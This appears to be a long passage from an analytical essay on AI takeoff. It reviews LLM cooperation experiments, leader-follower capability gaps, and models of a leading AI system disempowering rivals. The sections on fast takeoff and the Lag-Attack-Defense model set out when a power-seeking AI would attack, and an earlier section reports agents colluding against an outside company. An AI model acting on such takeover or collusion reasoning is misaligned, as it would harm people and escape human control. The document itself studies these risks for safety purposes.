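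The first comparisons suggested that stronger reasoning makes agents cooperate less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play a 15-round game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could contribute to a common pool. Agents could also choose between a group that let members reward and punish each other, at their own expense, and one that did not. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people had contributed in an earlier experiment, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

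The title overstates the results, though. When o3-mini, another reasoning model, reasoned more, its contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but its payoffs fell to below the 40 tokens a round that agents would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. The agents that cooperated well also enforced their norm differently from the people in the earlier experiment. Those people punished more than they rewarded, while the non-reasoning models relied mostly on rewards and GPT-4o never punished. Millidge argues that anger at cheats does much to sustain human cooperation, but these agents cooperated with little that resembled it.

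Some capable models failed to cooperate even when they had nothing to lose by it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave each of ten agents information that others needed for their tasks and told all of them to maximize the group's revenue. An agent neither gained nor lost by sharing. Over 20 rounds, groups running o3 completed 17 percent of the tasks that perfect play would have achieved, against 50 percent for the weaker o3-mini and 79 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When software answered every request automatically, the o3 groups reached 95 percent, so they had evidently understood the task but withheld information. A small bonus for sharing helped models of this type, which suggests that they had been considering their own payoffs despite the instructions.

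More recent models cooperate, but often conditionally. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that three reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, scored an average of 91 for cooperation with generous partners and 18 with extortionate ones. This is roughly the recommended strategy in the theory of repeated games. A model that treats a cooperating partner well may therefore not do the same for a partner that can't respond.

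The last round of a game gives a better idea of that, because a player who knows the game is ending doesn't have to worry about how the other player will respond. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the earlier worked example. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5 percent. Across the games of this type, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten, whereas people typically do so 10 to 20 percent of the time.

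Gemini 3 Pro behaved like the people in Hart's first group, who follow rules only while they benefit from doing so. Claude's behavior looks more promising. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but acknowledges that it may simply not have reasoned backward from the end of the game. A ten-round game is also very different from a real opportunity to take power, where the gain from defecting would be far larger.

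Memory, one of Millidge's conditions, doesn't always help cooperation. In one of the four dilemmas in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-120B, answering without explicit reasoning, cooperated about 86 percent of the time with a short record of past rounds and 9 percent with the longest. In another dilemma, it cooperated every time at every record length except the shortest. A longer record may contain more old defections, so whether it supports a norm presumably depends on how readily agents forgive.

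### When similar behavior is a norm

A group may lack a norm even if everyone contributes, because the agents may be copying each other or each may have calculated that contributing would benefit it. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) tried to separate these cases by privately asking agents after every round what the others typically contributed and what agents ought to contribute. The experiment used four small models. Twelve agents in groups of four played 20 rounds, and each unit an agent contributed returned only 0.4 units to that agent.

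The agents came to agree closely on how others typically behaved, but less closely on how agents should behave. In groups that also held discussions, the standard deviation of answers on a scale from 0 to 10 fell from 0.85 to 0.10 for typical behavior and from 1.01 to 0.32 for proper behavior. If this is representative, a shared sense of obligation forms more slowly than shared habits, even among agents that talk to each other every round. However, the researchers included the answers in the agents' later instructions, which alone raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units.

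Muralidharan and colleagues also let agents rate each other and form groups with those they rated highly. This kind of partner choice, which Baumard and his coauthors credit with much of human fairness, had little effect here. Agents that contributed less than their groupmates received worse ratings and had fewer chances to choose their groupmates, but they hardly changed what they contributed next. Groups rarely excluded anyone, and twenty rounds may have been too few for a bad reputation to hurt an agent much.

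### Mixed groups and unequal power

Most of these experiments filled each group with copies of one model. A slow takeoff with many developers would put different models together, and they may misread each other. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents announced whether they would order a cheap or an expensive dish before ordering. A single Llama agent among Claude agents believed the others when they said they would order the cheap dish, so it ordered the cheap dish too, but they ordered the expensive one. It earned 0.02 per round and they earned 2.62. A single Claude agent among GPT agents earned exactly as much as they did. The gaps were much smaller in the other games, so mixing models doesn't always lead to exploitation. But agents with the same formal position may not be peers if one of them is too trusting.

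Openly unequal power can be more damaging. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents draw on a shared resource for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to 120, but if less than 12 remained, the resource was permanently gone. In one version, all four agents had equal rights. In another, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others took. In a third, a "king" also chose last and could take everything that was left. The table gives the percentage of runs, out of five for each model and version, in which the resource lasted all 12 rounds.

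| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The kings that let the resource collapse had good reason to hold back. With GPT-4o-mini, the four agents in the king's game earned an average of 42 points combined, while each agent in the equal game earned about 258. The king would have earned far more in the equal game, and the same is true for the other three models whose resource never survived under a king. The experiment therefore shows that inequality let one agent's bad judgment ruin everyone, including itself, when the others couldn't stop it. It doesn't test the case that worries Hume and Hart, in which the strong benefit from oppressing the weak.

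*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) comes closer to the threshold reasoning. It varied the gap between the values two agents placed on the outcome of their dealings. While the gap was small, they kept acting as equals, and one passed up moves that would have benefited it more in the short run. Beyond a certain point, both abruptly switched to selfish play. If larger systems behave this way, a leader gradually pulling ahead might stop cooperating with little warning.

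### Replacing the agents

Human norms pass between generations born with much the same temperament, but AI norms may have to survive a change of temperament every few months, when developers replace a model with its next version. Affonso found large shifts between versions in how often models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3. Size may explain part of OpenAI's decline, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. Still, if a company replaced its negotiating agent with a newer version, its partners' trust in the agent could easily become misplaced.

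Written records can pass some of a norm on to a new version, as survivors in the donor game passed on their strategies. How much of the norm an agent adopts from them depends on the agent. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new GPT-4o agents were often less generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. An agent might instead try to bind its successor. DiGiovanni gives the example of delegating later bargaining to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. At present, though, developers decide how successors are trained, and the next leading system may come from a different developer.

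Rapid replacement does little harm to a convention that a new group can rebuild in 15 rounds, but it is a serious problem for norms about dealings that unfold over months. A model in use for six months would see only two deliveries under the chip-sharing agreement, which is hardly enough to learn whether a partner is reliable. Contracts, and the companies and governments that outlast any one model, would have to preserve these norms because the agents couldn't.

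### Cooperation at someone else's expense

A price-fixing cartel has everything a cooperative norm needs. Each company gives up the sales it could win by undercutting the others, all of them watch for cheating and retaliate against it, and every member ends up richer. The members may be completely honest with each other, but their customers pay higher prices. Collusion, in this sense, is cooperation that benefits its members by harming outsiders who never agreed to it.

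We can't tell from the games described so far whether a norm is moral or collusive, because nobody outside the group has anything to lose. When agents in the donor game help each other, the extra resources come from the experimenters. Vallinder and Hughes recognize that cooperation can be harmful, as when agents representing different companies manipulate prices together, but they leave open how to create agents that cooperate when it benefits society but not otherwise. A useful experiment would offer a group a way to increase its joint payoff by harming a third party that can't retaliate. If groups with stronger internal norms took the offer less often, that would be some evidence that their norms were becoming moral.

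In the nearest real case, many OpenAI agents coordinated with each other in July against an outside company, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the research nonprofit METR. Since a single developer made all of these agents, their cooperation doesn't show that rival systems would reach agreements. But it does show that AI agents can cooperate extensively while harming outsiders, and humans could be the outsiders in deals between AI systems.

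### What the models already knew

Every model in these experiments was trained on text about fairness and revenge, and very likely about the prisoner's dilemma itself, before it interacted with another agent. When a group of such agents becomes cooperative, the interaction may have produced the norm, or it may only have brought out a tendency the models already had from training. Affonso's results suggest that training is the main influence, because the identity of a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperativeness than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

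The same problem affects the donor game, the experiment that looks most like evolution. New Claude agents were frequently more generous than the survivors they learned from, so cooperation could have increased even if survival had been random, because Claude tends to write generous strategies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule this out, and its own experiment includes a comparison condition without selection. Without such a control, it's hard to attribute a norm to competition among peers.

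In these experiments, the models' parameters stayed fixed during play, and only the text in their instructions and memories changed. Humans, by contrast, had many generations in which living with others could alter their temperament. The experiments can show that agents pick up a rule within a few dozen rounds, but not whether agents would come to care about keeping it, because the setup couldn't change what they cared about. It would be more informative to train agents from the start among peers, without human moral language, and see what they came to value, but none of the experiments did this.

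## How the speed of growth sets the gap between leader and followers

How long AI systems remain peers depends partly on how quickly a lead in time becomes a lead in capability. Two quantities matter here: the *lead time*, which is how long the second developer needs to reach the first's current level, and the *doubling time*, which is how long a stated measure of capability takes to double.

Suppose all developers move along the same exponential path, with capability doubling every D months, and the follower trails by L months. The follower is now as capable as the leader was L months ago. Since then the leader's capability has doubled L/D times, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

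2^(L/D).

For a lead of four months, this gives:

| Doubling time | Doublings in four months | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1/3 | 1.26 |
| 4 months | 1 | 2 |
| 1 month | 4 | 16 |
| 1 week | about 17 | about 170,000 |

The follower is four months behind the leader in every row. That delay hardly matters when capability doubles once a year. If capability doubles every week, a follower has to be within a week of the leader to have at least half its capability.

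However, the formula gives the size of a lead on some scale of capability, not how much power the lead brings. A system that is 16 times better at programming isn't 16 times more likely to win a conflict, which may also depend on chips, factories and allies. A small lead in hacking might let a system find the one flaw that gives it control of a rival's computers, while a system that is far better at planning might achieve very little if it has no machines to command.

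Millidge thinks a self-improving system can pull away only if its capability doubles in much less time than its nearest competitor needs to catch up. Training a successor currently takes perhaps three to six months, so a leader a few months ahead would complete only one or two rounds of improvement before its rivals began theirs. He allows that some improvements could be faster, since developers can change the software around a model without retraining it.

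### When returns to self-improvement rise or fall

Under exponential growth, every doubling takes as long as the one before. That may not hold once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. A simple way to represent the alternatives is to let capability C grow at the rate

dC/dt = k × C^p,

where k is a constant and p describes the returns to self-improvement. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is less than 1, returns diminish and each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time.

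If p = 1/2, the leader's and the follower's capabilities each grow with the square of the time since they started. A follower that starts four months after the leader stays four months behind, but the ratio between their capabilities shrinks. Eight months after the leader began, it is four times as capable as the follower. The ratio falls to 1.44 after two years and 1.07 after ten.

With p = 2, the leader's relative advantage grows instead. Under the equation, capability becomes infinite on a particular date, though in practice some limit missing from the equation would slow growth before then. Twelve months before that date, the leader is 1.33 times as capable as a follower four months behind. One month before, it is five times as capable, and one day before, more than 120 times. A lead that looked harmless for years can become enormous within weeks, even though the follower is still only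 four months behind.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines which case applies to AI research. It distinguishes two effects of better algorithms. Each improvement usually makes the next one harder to find, as in most industries, but it also makes AI more capable and so more useful in research. Progress accelerates without more researchers or computing power if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent. Suppose a 1 percent improvement would raise that rate by 0.4 percent if AI gave no help with research. If help from more capable AI adds 0.5 percentage points, the total is 0.9 percent and progress eventually slows. If it adds 0.7 points, the total is 1.1 percent and progress speeds up.

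To estimate the real numbers, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded, whereas reaching the 15 percent threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

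The calculation is rough, and its errors could go either way. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and engineering labor is only part of research effort. But an average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19 percent, above the threshold. The researchers expect the return to be rising, and they note OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. So the estimate is some evidence that returns were diminishing over the whole period, but it doesn't rule out a recent change. AI may have kept improving quickly because companies were also adding researchers and chips, both of which had been growing roughly threefold a year.

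Even a real acceleration could be brief. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive stages, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that stage almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. The leader gets this gain first, but the follower can get it later, so the gap that opens between them closes again.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the time it takes to turn an improvement into a working successor. He compares how much a gain in AI ability helps later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. The ratio of the first to the second, R, determines whether a small advantage grows or fades from one development cycle to the next. If R is greater than 1, the advantage grows, but by no more than a factor of R per cycle, however much research the developer does. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, a small advantage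 takes at least six months to double. This supports Millidge's doubts for as long as developers need months to produce a successor, but it would offer little reassurance about a system that could update itself continuously.

With strong enough feedback, though, a lead of a few months can be decisive. Burtsev picked two points on his capability scale to stand for human-level and far superhuman AI. In his model, going from the first to the second takes 72 years without feedback and less than six months in the scenario with the strongest feedback. In that scenario, a follower four months behind on the same path would have reached human level only about six weeks before the leader became far superhuman. Burtsev chose these settings to show how the model behaves, not to forecast.

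### Whether a lead lasts as progress accelerates

The calculations so far assume that the follower stays four months behind while everything else speeds up. An argument that Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2019 and later withdrew is mainly about whether that lag would stay constant.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's expectation that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Many people had concluded that no single project could take over the world, because others would always be close behind. Kokotajlo replied that being close behind might not help the others. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. He thought Germany in 1939, for example, would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If progress becomes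 10 to 100 times faster, he argued, a lead of only 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage.

A project would still have to build up and keep such a lead, and Kokotajlo used a simple model to show how. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Everyone can use the published ideas, but only the leader can use its own secret ones, so it can pull ahead even though the rest of the world combined discovers more. The leader has to keep those ideas secret for this to work. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people and institutions would be much the same as today. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. He also thought investors or governments could support a project for years, so it wouldn't have to sell its discoveries. Even in a takeoff of this kind,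 he put the chance that a single project would be able to take over at 30 percent or more.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a follower is 36 ideas behind the leader and gains one idea a month. It would reach the leader's present position in three years. If it gained ten ideas a month, it would get there in less than four months, and the leader would need to be 360 ideas ahead to keep a three-year lead.

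He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is the case where every project relies entirely on its own secret ideas. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from published work, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

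Suppose the doubling time in the formula falls from twelve months to one. If the follower stays four months behind, the leader's advantage grows from a factor of 1.26 to a factor of 16. But if the extra progress comes from ideas that everybody can use, the leader might remain only 1.26 times as capable, and its lead would fall from four months to about ten days. Kokotajlo was probably right that a shorter lead would be enough in a faster world, but he overlooked that faster progress also shortens leads when developers share most of it. Whether AI systems have peers therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress others can use, as well as on how fast everyone is progressing.

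Faster progress doesn't have to mean a larger gap between leader and followers. In Burtsev's scenarios, when laboratories keep most improvements to themselves, the one with the strongest feedback gradually pulls ahead of the others. In an open network, each laboratory's improvements help the others. The open network gets from human-level to far superhuman AI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the closed laboratories, even though it starts with less research effort.

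Kokotajlo kept parts of his original argument. He still thought that a technological lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough for a decisive strategic advantage and that such leads were reasonably common. He also suggested that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough to gain that advantage, though he gave no calculation for the figure. In the discussion below his review, he tentatively held that a decisive advantage was more likely than in past accelerations, because leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research.

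Automating research could bring back the conditions his first argument depended on. If a company's own unreleased models do most of its research, its progress depends less on published work, so its lead should shrink less as progress accelerates. Stolen model weights would shrink the lead, since one theft could give a rival the product of months of research.

### What current leads show

Leads among released models have become short. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the top position changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports. These figures count a change of lead whenever a company replaces its own top model, even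 if no rival has caught up. The index also can't include models that nobody outside the company has been allowed to test.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so how far they trail closed models gives an idea of how quickly a capability becomes widely available. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points, compared with its earlier estimate of three months and about 7 points. The lag is longer in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about 7 months in a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. The cyber figure may matter more for power, since a system could use those skills directly against a rival.

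A lag of this kind usually measures how long ago a closed model had the follower's current score, which may differ from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) warns about this using a different index. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. A similar doubt applies to Epoch AI's figures, which show the top score rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, closing an 8-point gap would take nearly seven months.

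These numbers give a rough estimate of the leader's advantage. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues used, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. Fourteen points a year therefore corresponds to a doubling about every four months, and an 8-point gap to a factor of about 3.4 in effective compute. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time, gives a similar result. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, so a four-month lag corresponds to a factor of about 2.6 in time horizon. METR has since cautioned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the strongest models may already exceed.

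On these scales, the best open-weight models have roughly 30 to 40 percent of the leader's capability. In raw index points, however, an 8-point gap is only about 5 percent of OpenAI o3's score. Cunningham and colleagues, for mathematical convenience, define capability as the exponential of the index, which makes the same gap a factor of about 3,000. We can't tell from any of these numbers whether the weaker model could resist the stronger one.

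Epoch AI found that growth in its capabilities index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 after April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Since then the index has risen in a nearly straight line, which suggests a fairly constant doubling time. The public data therefore show one acceleration so far, but not the steadily shortening doubling times that would turn a small lead into a large one.

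An acceleration inside a company might not appear in public data until later. Sarma and colleagues think frontier laboratories are best placed to track how far AI is automating their research, and that outsiders' inferences from indirect signs are far less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues report some figures that Anthropic has published. The amount of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and Anthropic chose and ran the comparison itself. But both figures suggest that its models are doing a growing share of its research, which is the change that could keep a lead from shrinking.

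### Limits set by the physical world

Kokotajlo compares Germany in 1939 with the world of 1910, but Germany in 1939 had already built its tanks and aircraft. A laboratory four months ahead in software would still have to develop and manufacture whatever it wanted to use against its rivals.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that experiments limit how fast this can go. Better reasoning can help a system choose what to test, but cells still take time to grow and materials take time to fail. In his simulation, an agent looks for useful discoveries among many dead ends. With probability β it picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of success on each test is

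β + (1 − β) × r.

If every hypothesis is productive, a smarter agent (β = 0.9) has no advantage over a less capable one (β = 0.1), because both always succeed. If productive hypotheses are extremely rare, the smarter agent succeeds nearly nine times as often, but never more than that. In the simulation, it finished up to 8.9 times faster. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

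Luuk assumed in his simulation that a test takes equally long for every agent, so the results show what follows from a limit on experiments, but not that the limit is fixed. A highly capable system might run thousands of tests at once, design one experiment that answers several questions, or replace some tests with accurate computer models. Luuk acknowledges that automated laboratories could shorten experiments. His model also has no competing developers. His argument is strongest for inventions that require a long sequence of slow experiments, each depending on the result of the one before.

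Hardware can also slow the leader down. In another of Burtsev's scenarios, far superhuman AI needs 100 times as much computing capacity as human-level AI, and capacity grows by roughly a quarter each year. Hardware doesn't delay the transition if, when human-level AI arrives, there is already eight times as much capacity as it needs, but if there is only twice as much, the leader has to wait for new data centers and power before it can use everything its software makes possible. Such projects can also meet opposition, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data center projects that developers canceled in the first three months of 2026 after local protests.

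Whether a hardware shortage helps followers depends on who owns the hardware. If all developers face the same shortage, followers can catch up while the leader waits. If the leader already owns most of the chips, the shortage holds its rivals back more and preserves its lead.

Most of these limits apply much less to software, where a system can test an idea in seconds. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to accelerate in easily checked work such as programming and mathematics than across the whole economy. Different abilities may therefore double at different rates. If a system's programming ability doubles every week and its manufacturing ability doubles every year, a four-month lead would put it about 170,000 times ahead in programming but only 1.26 times ahead in manufacturing. Such a system could have much the same factories as its rivals and still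 have no peers, if it could disable those rivals through software alone before they could respond.

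## Fast takeoff and a system without peers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether the leading AI project could turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage. He thought a machine that became superintelligent a few months before any other might have enough time to deal with its potential rivals and establish a singleton. How much a few months matters depends on how long takeoff lasts. If takeoff lasts three weeks and the second project is three months behind, the leader will be far beyond human level before the second project's takeoff has started. If takeoff lasts three years, the two projects will go through most of it at the same time.

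An agent may also have such an advantage and not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to take over the world. In *Superintelligent takeover*, which draws on Bostrom's chapter, Walker attributes this restraint to human considerations and thinks a similarly dominant AI might face few such barriers. Attitudes to risk may be one difference. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggested that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of world supremacy and destruction. An AI that was indifferent to risk and wanted the resources of distant space might accept it.

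### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several superintelligences would probably be safer for humans than one. They built a simple model of the race between a leading AI system and a follower. They assume that both systems seek power, that the leader attacks as soon as it can, and that the follower prepares a defense as soon as it can. An attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival with no defense in place. The model has four parameters, each a length of time.

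- *Takeoff time* (TT) is how long a new system takes to start pursuing its goals autonomously and become able to plan and carry out an attack or a defense. Each system has its own takeoff in this sense, and it may end before the system is superintelligent.
- *Lag time* (LT) is how long after the start of the leader's takeoff the follower's takeoff begins.
- *Attack time* (AT) is how long a system needs, once its takeoff is over, to plan and carry out an attack.
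- *Defense time* (DT) is how long it needs, once its takeoff is over, to plan and carry out a defense.

If the leader's takeoff begins on day 0, its attack comes on day TT + AT. The follower's defense is ready on day LT + TT + DT. The leader therefore ends up alone if TT + AT is less than LT + TT + DT, and since takeoff time appears on both sides, this reduces to

AT < LT + DT.

In one of their examples, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defense takes 50 and the lag is 51. If the units are days and takeoff takes 30 days, the leader attacks on day 130, one day before the follower's defense is ready, and wins. If a shortage of resources makes both attack and defense take 50% longer while the lag stays at 51 days, the leader attacks on day 180. The follower's defense has been ready since day 156, so both systems survive.

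Takeoff time doesn't change the result in either case. If takeoff took 300 days instead of 30, the attack and the defense would both come 270 days later. This is surprising because people usually expect a slow takeoff to favor a world with many powerful systems.

### How speed still matters

Takeoff time cancels because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that it is the same for both systems. They mention that this might be wrong if making a system safe also makes it slightly less capable. Suppose a careful follower's takeoff takes 10 percent longer than the leader's. With the slower attack and defense of the second example, if the leader's takeoff lasts 30 days, the follower's takes three days longer and the follower still survives. If the leader's takeoff lasts 300 days, the follower's takes 30 days longer, and the leader attacks on day 450, six days before the follower's defense is ready.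 So a long takeoff can hurt a follower that is slower at every stage.

The model also assumes that nobody prepares a defense for the follower until its takeoff is over, but human engineers could start much earlier. Suppose they begin securing the follower's computers when the leader's takeoff starts, and need 150 days. If the leader's takeoff lasts 30 days and its attack takes another 100, they finish 20 days too late. If the takeoff lasts 300 days, they finish with 250 days to spare. This is probably the main reason to expect a slow takeoff to protect followers, and it depends on people noticing the danger and acting on it.

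Speed also changes how long attacks and defenses take. Rearranged, the condition is that the leader wins if AT − DT < LT, so the follower survives only if its defense is quicker than the leader's attack by more than the lag. In the second example, defense is 75 days quicker than attack and the lag is 51 days, so the follower is safe. If both systems work twice as fast, defense is only 37.5 days quicker, and the follower loses. Faster systems therefore make the same lag more dangerous even when attack and defense speed up equally. The lag itself may shrink as progress accelerates, as Kokotajlo came to accept, but only to the extent that followers can use the leader's discoveries.

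The results depend heavily on the assumed times. If someone expects a lag of months and attacks and defenses that take days, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrative probabilities give at least a 92 percent chance that one system ends up alone. With averages of 15 days for the lag, 30 for an attack and 3 for a defense, the chance is about 0.3 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that attacks will be quick compared with both lags and defenses, mainly because a hacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed.

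This strongly favors the attacker. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and attacker and defender are equally good at finding them. If each side has a 10 percent chance of finding each flaw, the attacker finds at least one that the defender has missed about 61 percent of the time. At 50 percent, that rises to 94 percent. The defender has the advantage only when both sides find nearly every flaw. At 99 percent, the attacker succeeds about 9 percent of the time. So a period in which AI systems are good but not excellent at finding flaws could be more dangerous than the periods before and after it. In a slow takeoff, defenders may have time to find nearly all their flaws before any single system is strong enough to exploit them.

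### When the leader has a choice

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the leader decide whether to attack. If V is the value of winning, F the value of attacking and failing, N the value of not attacking, and p the probability of success, the leader attacks when

pV + (1 − p)F > N.

With made-up values of 100 for victory, 50 for peace and 0 for failure, the leading system attacks if its chance of success is above 50 percent. If trade with the follower raises the value of peace to 90, the chance must be above 90 percent. If failure would leave it no worse off than peace, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect such a system to value victory far more than peace, so they think it will nearly always attack unless failure would leave it much worse off. How much more it values victory depends heavily on its goals. A system with modest goals that others don't obstruct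 would gain little by defeating them.

The result changes little if each system can choose between attack and defense. A follower's attack succeeds only if it comes before the leader's defense, and the follower starts late. If it chooses to attack, the follower also risks being undefended when the leader strikes. But if neither system knows which is ahead, both have more reason to defend themselves. This uncertainty is quite likely if companies keep their best models secret, although secrecy may also leave a follower unaware that it needs a defense.

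Having more systems also makes a lone winner less likely, because the leader has to beat every one of them. If it had a 90 percent chance against each of ten rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would defeat all ten only about 35 percent of the time. The outcomes wouldn't be independent if the rivals ran on similar software, since one flaw could expose them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think that differences between systems reduce the chance of a lone winner.

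They are less hopeful about bargaining. The follower could offer the leader part of what the leader would gain by fighting, and both would avoid the damage. But each side has reasons to lie about its strength, and the leader might take the concessions and attack anyway. If the leader's advantage grows with time, the concessions also make a later attack easier. They acknowledge that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word. A system firmly disposed to honor agreements could also bargain credibly, but in the argument from peers, that is one of the dispositions that social life is supposed to produce.

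The basic model has only one round, so the systems can't develop norms through repeated interaction. Based on the earlier calculation of rounds, fast AI agents might exchange thousands of messages before an attack, but these exchanges wouldn't amount to social embedding if the leader already expected to win and had little use for the follower's cooperation.

### Whether a small lead is enough

In the model, an undefended follower loses even if it trails the leader only slightly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would be enough. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a country with level-30 AI might be able to dominate one with level-15 AI, but it doesn't follow that level 30 gives a decisive advantage over level 29. If AI develops continuously, there may be no single step at which the leader becomes able to defeat everyone else.

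Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar view about states in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it produced an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and could also undermine nuclear deterrence. If improvement were gradual, other states could keep up with their own projects, or interfere once they saw where the leader was heading.

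Economic size is another obstacle. In the reading-group discussion that Grace started, Christiano pointed out that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would account for only a modest share of world output. After a 1,000-fold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize everyone else's. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. They therefore disagree mostly about whether such changes will happen.

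A large gain in intelligence also may not bring the correspondingly large gain in power that Bostrom assumes. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, mentions this objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe that suggests something similar. If military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, a leader in AI still has to manufacture them.

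Followers can also narrow the gap themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level 5 would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival state could therefore probably steal the leader's model. If it expected to lose, it might also sabotage the leader's data centers or even bomb them. Both possibilities make dominance less certain, but they also make the period before it more violent and less suited to forming norms of cooperation.

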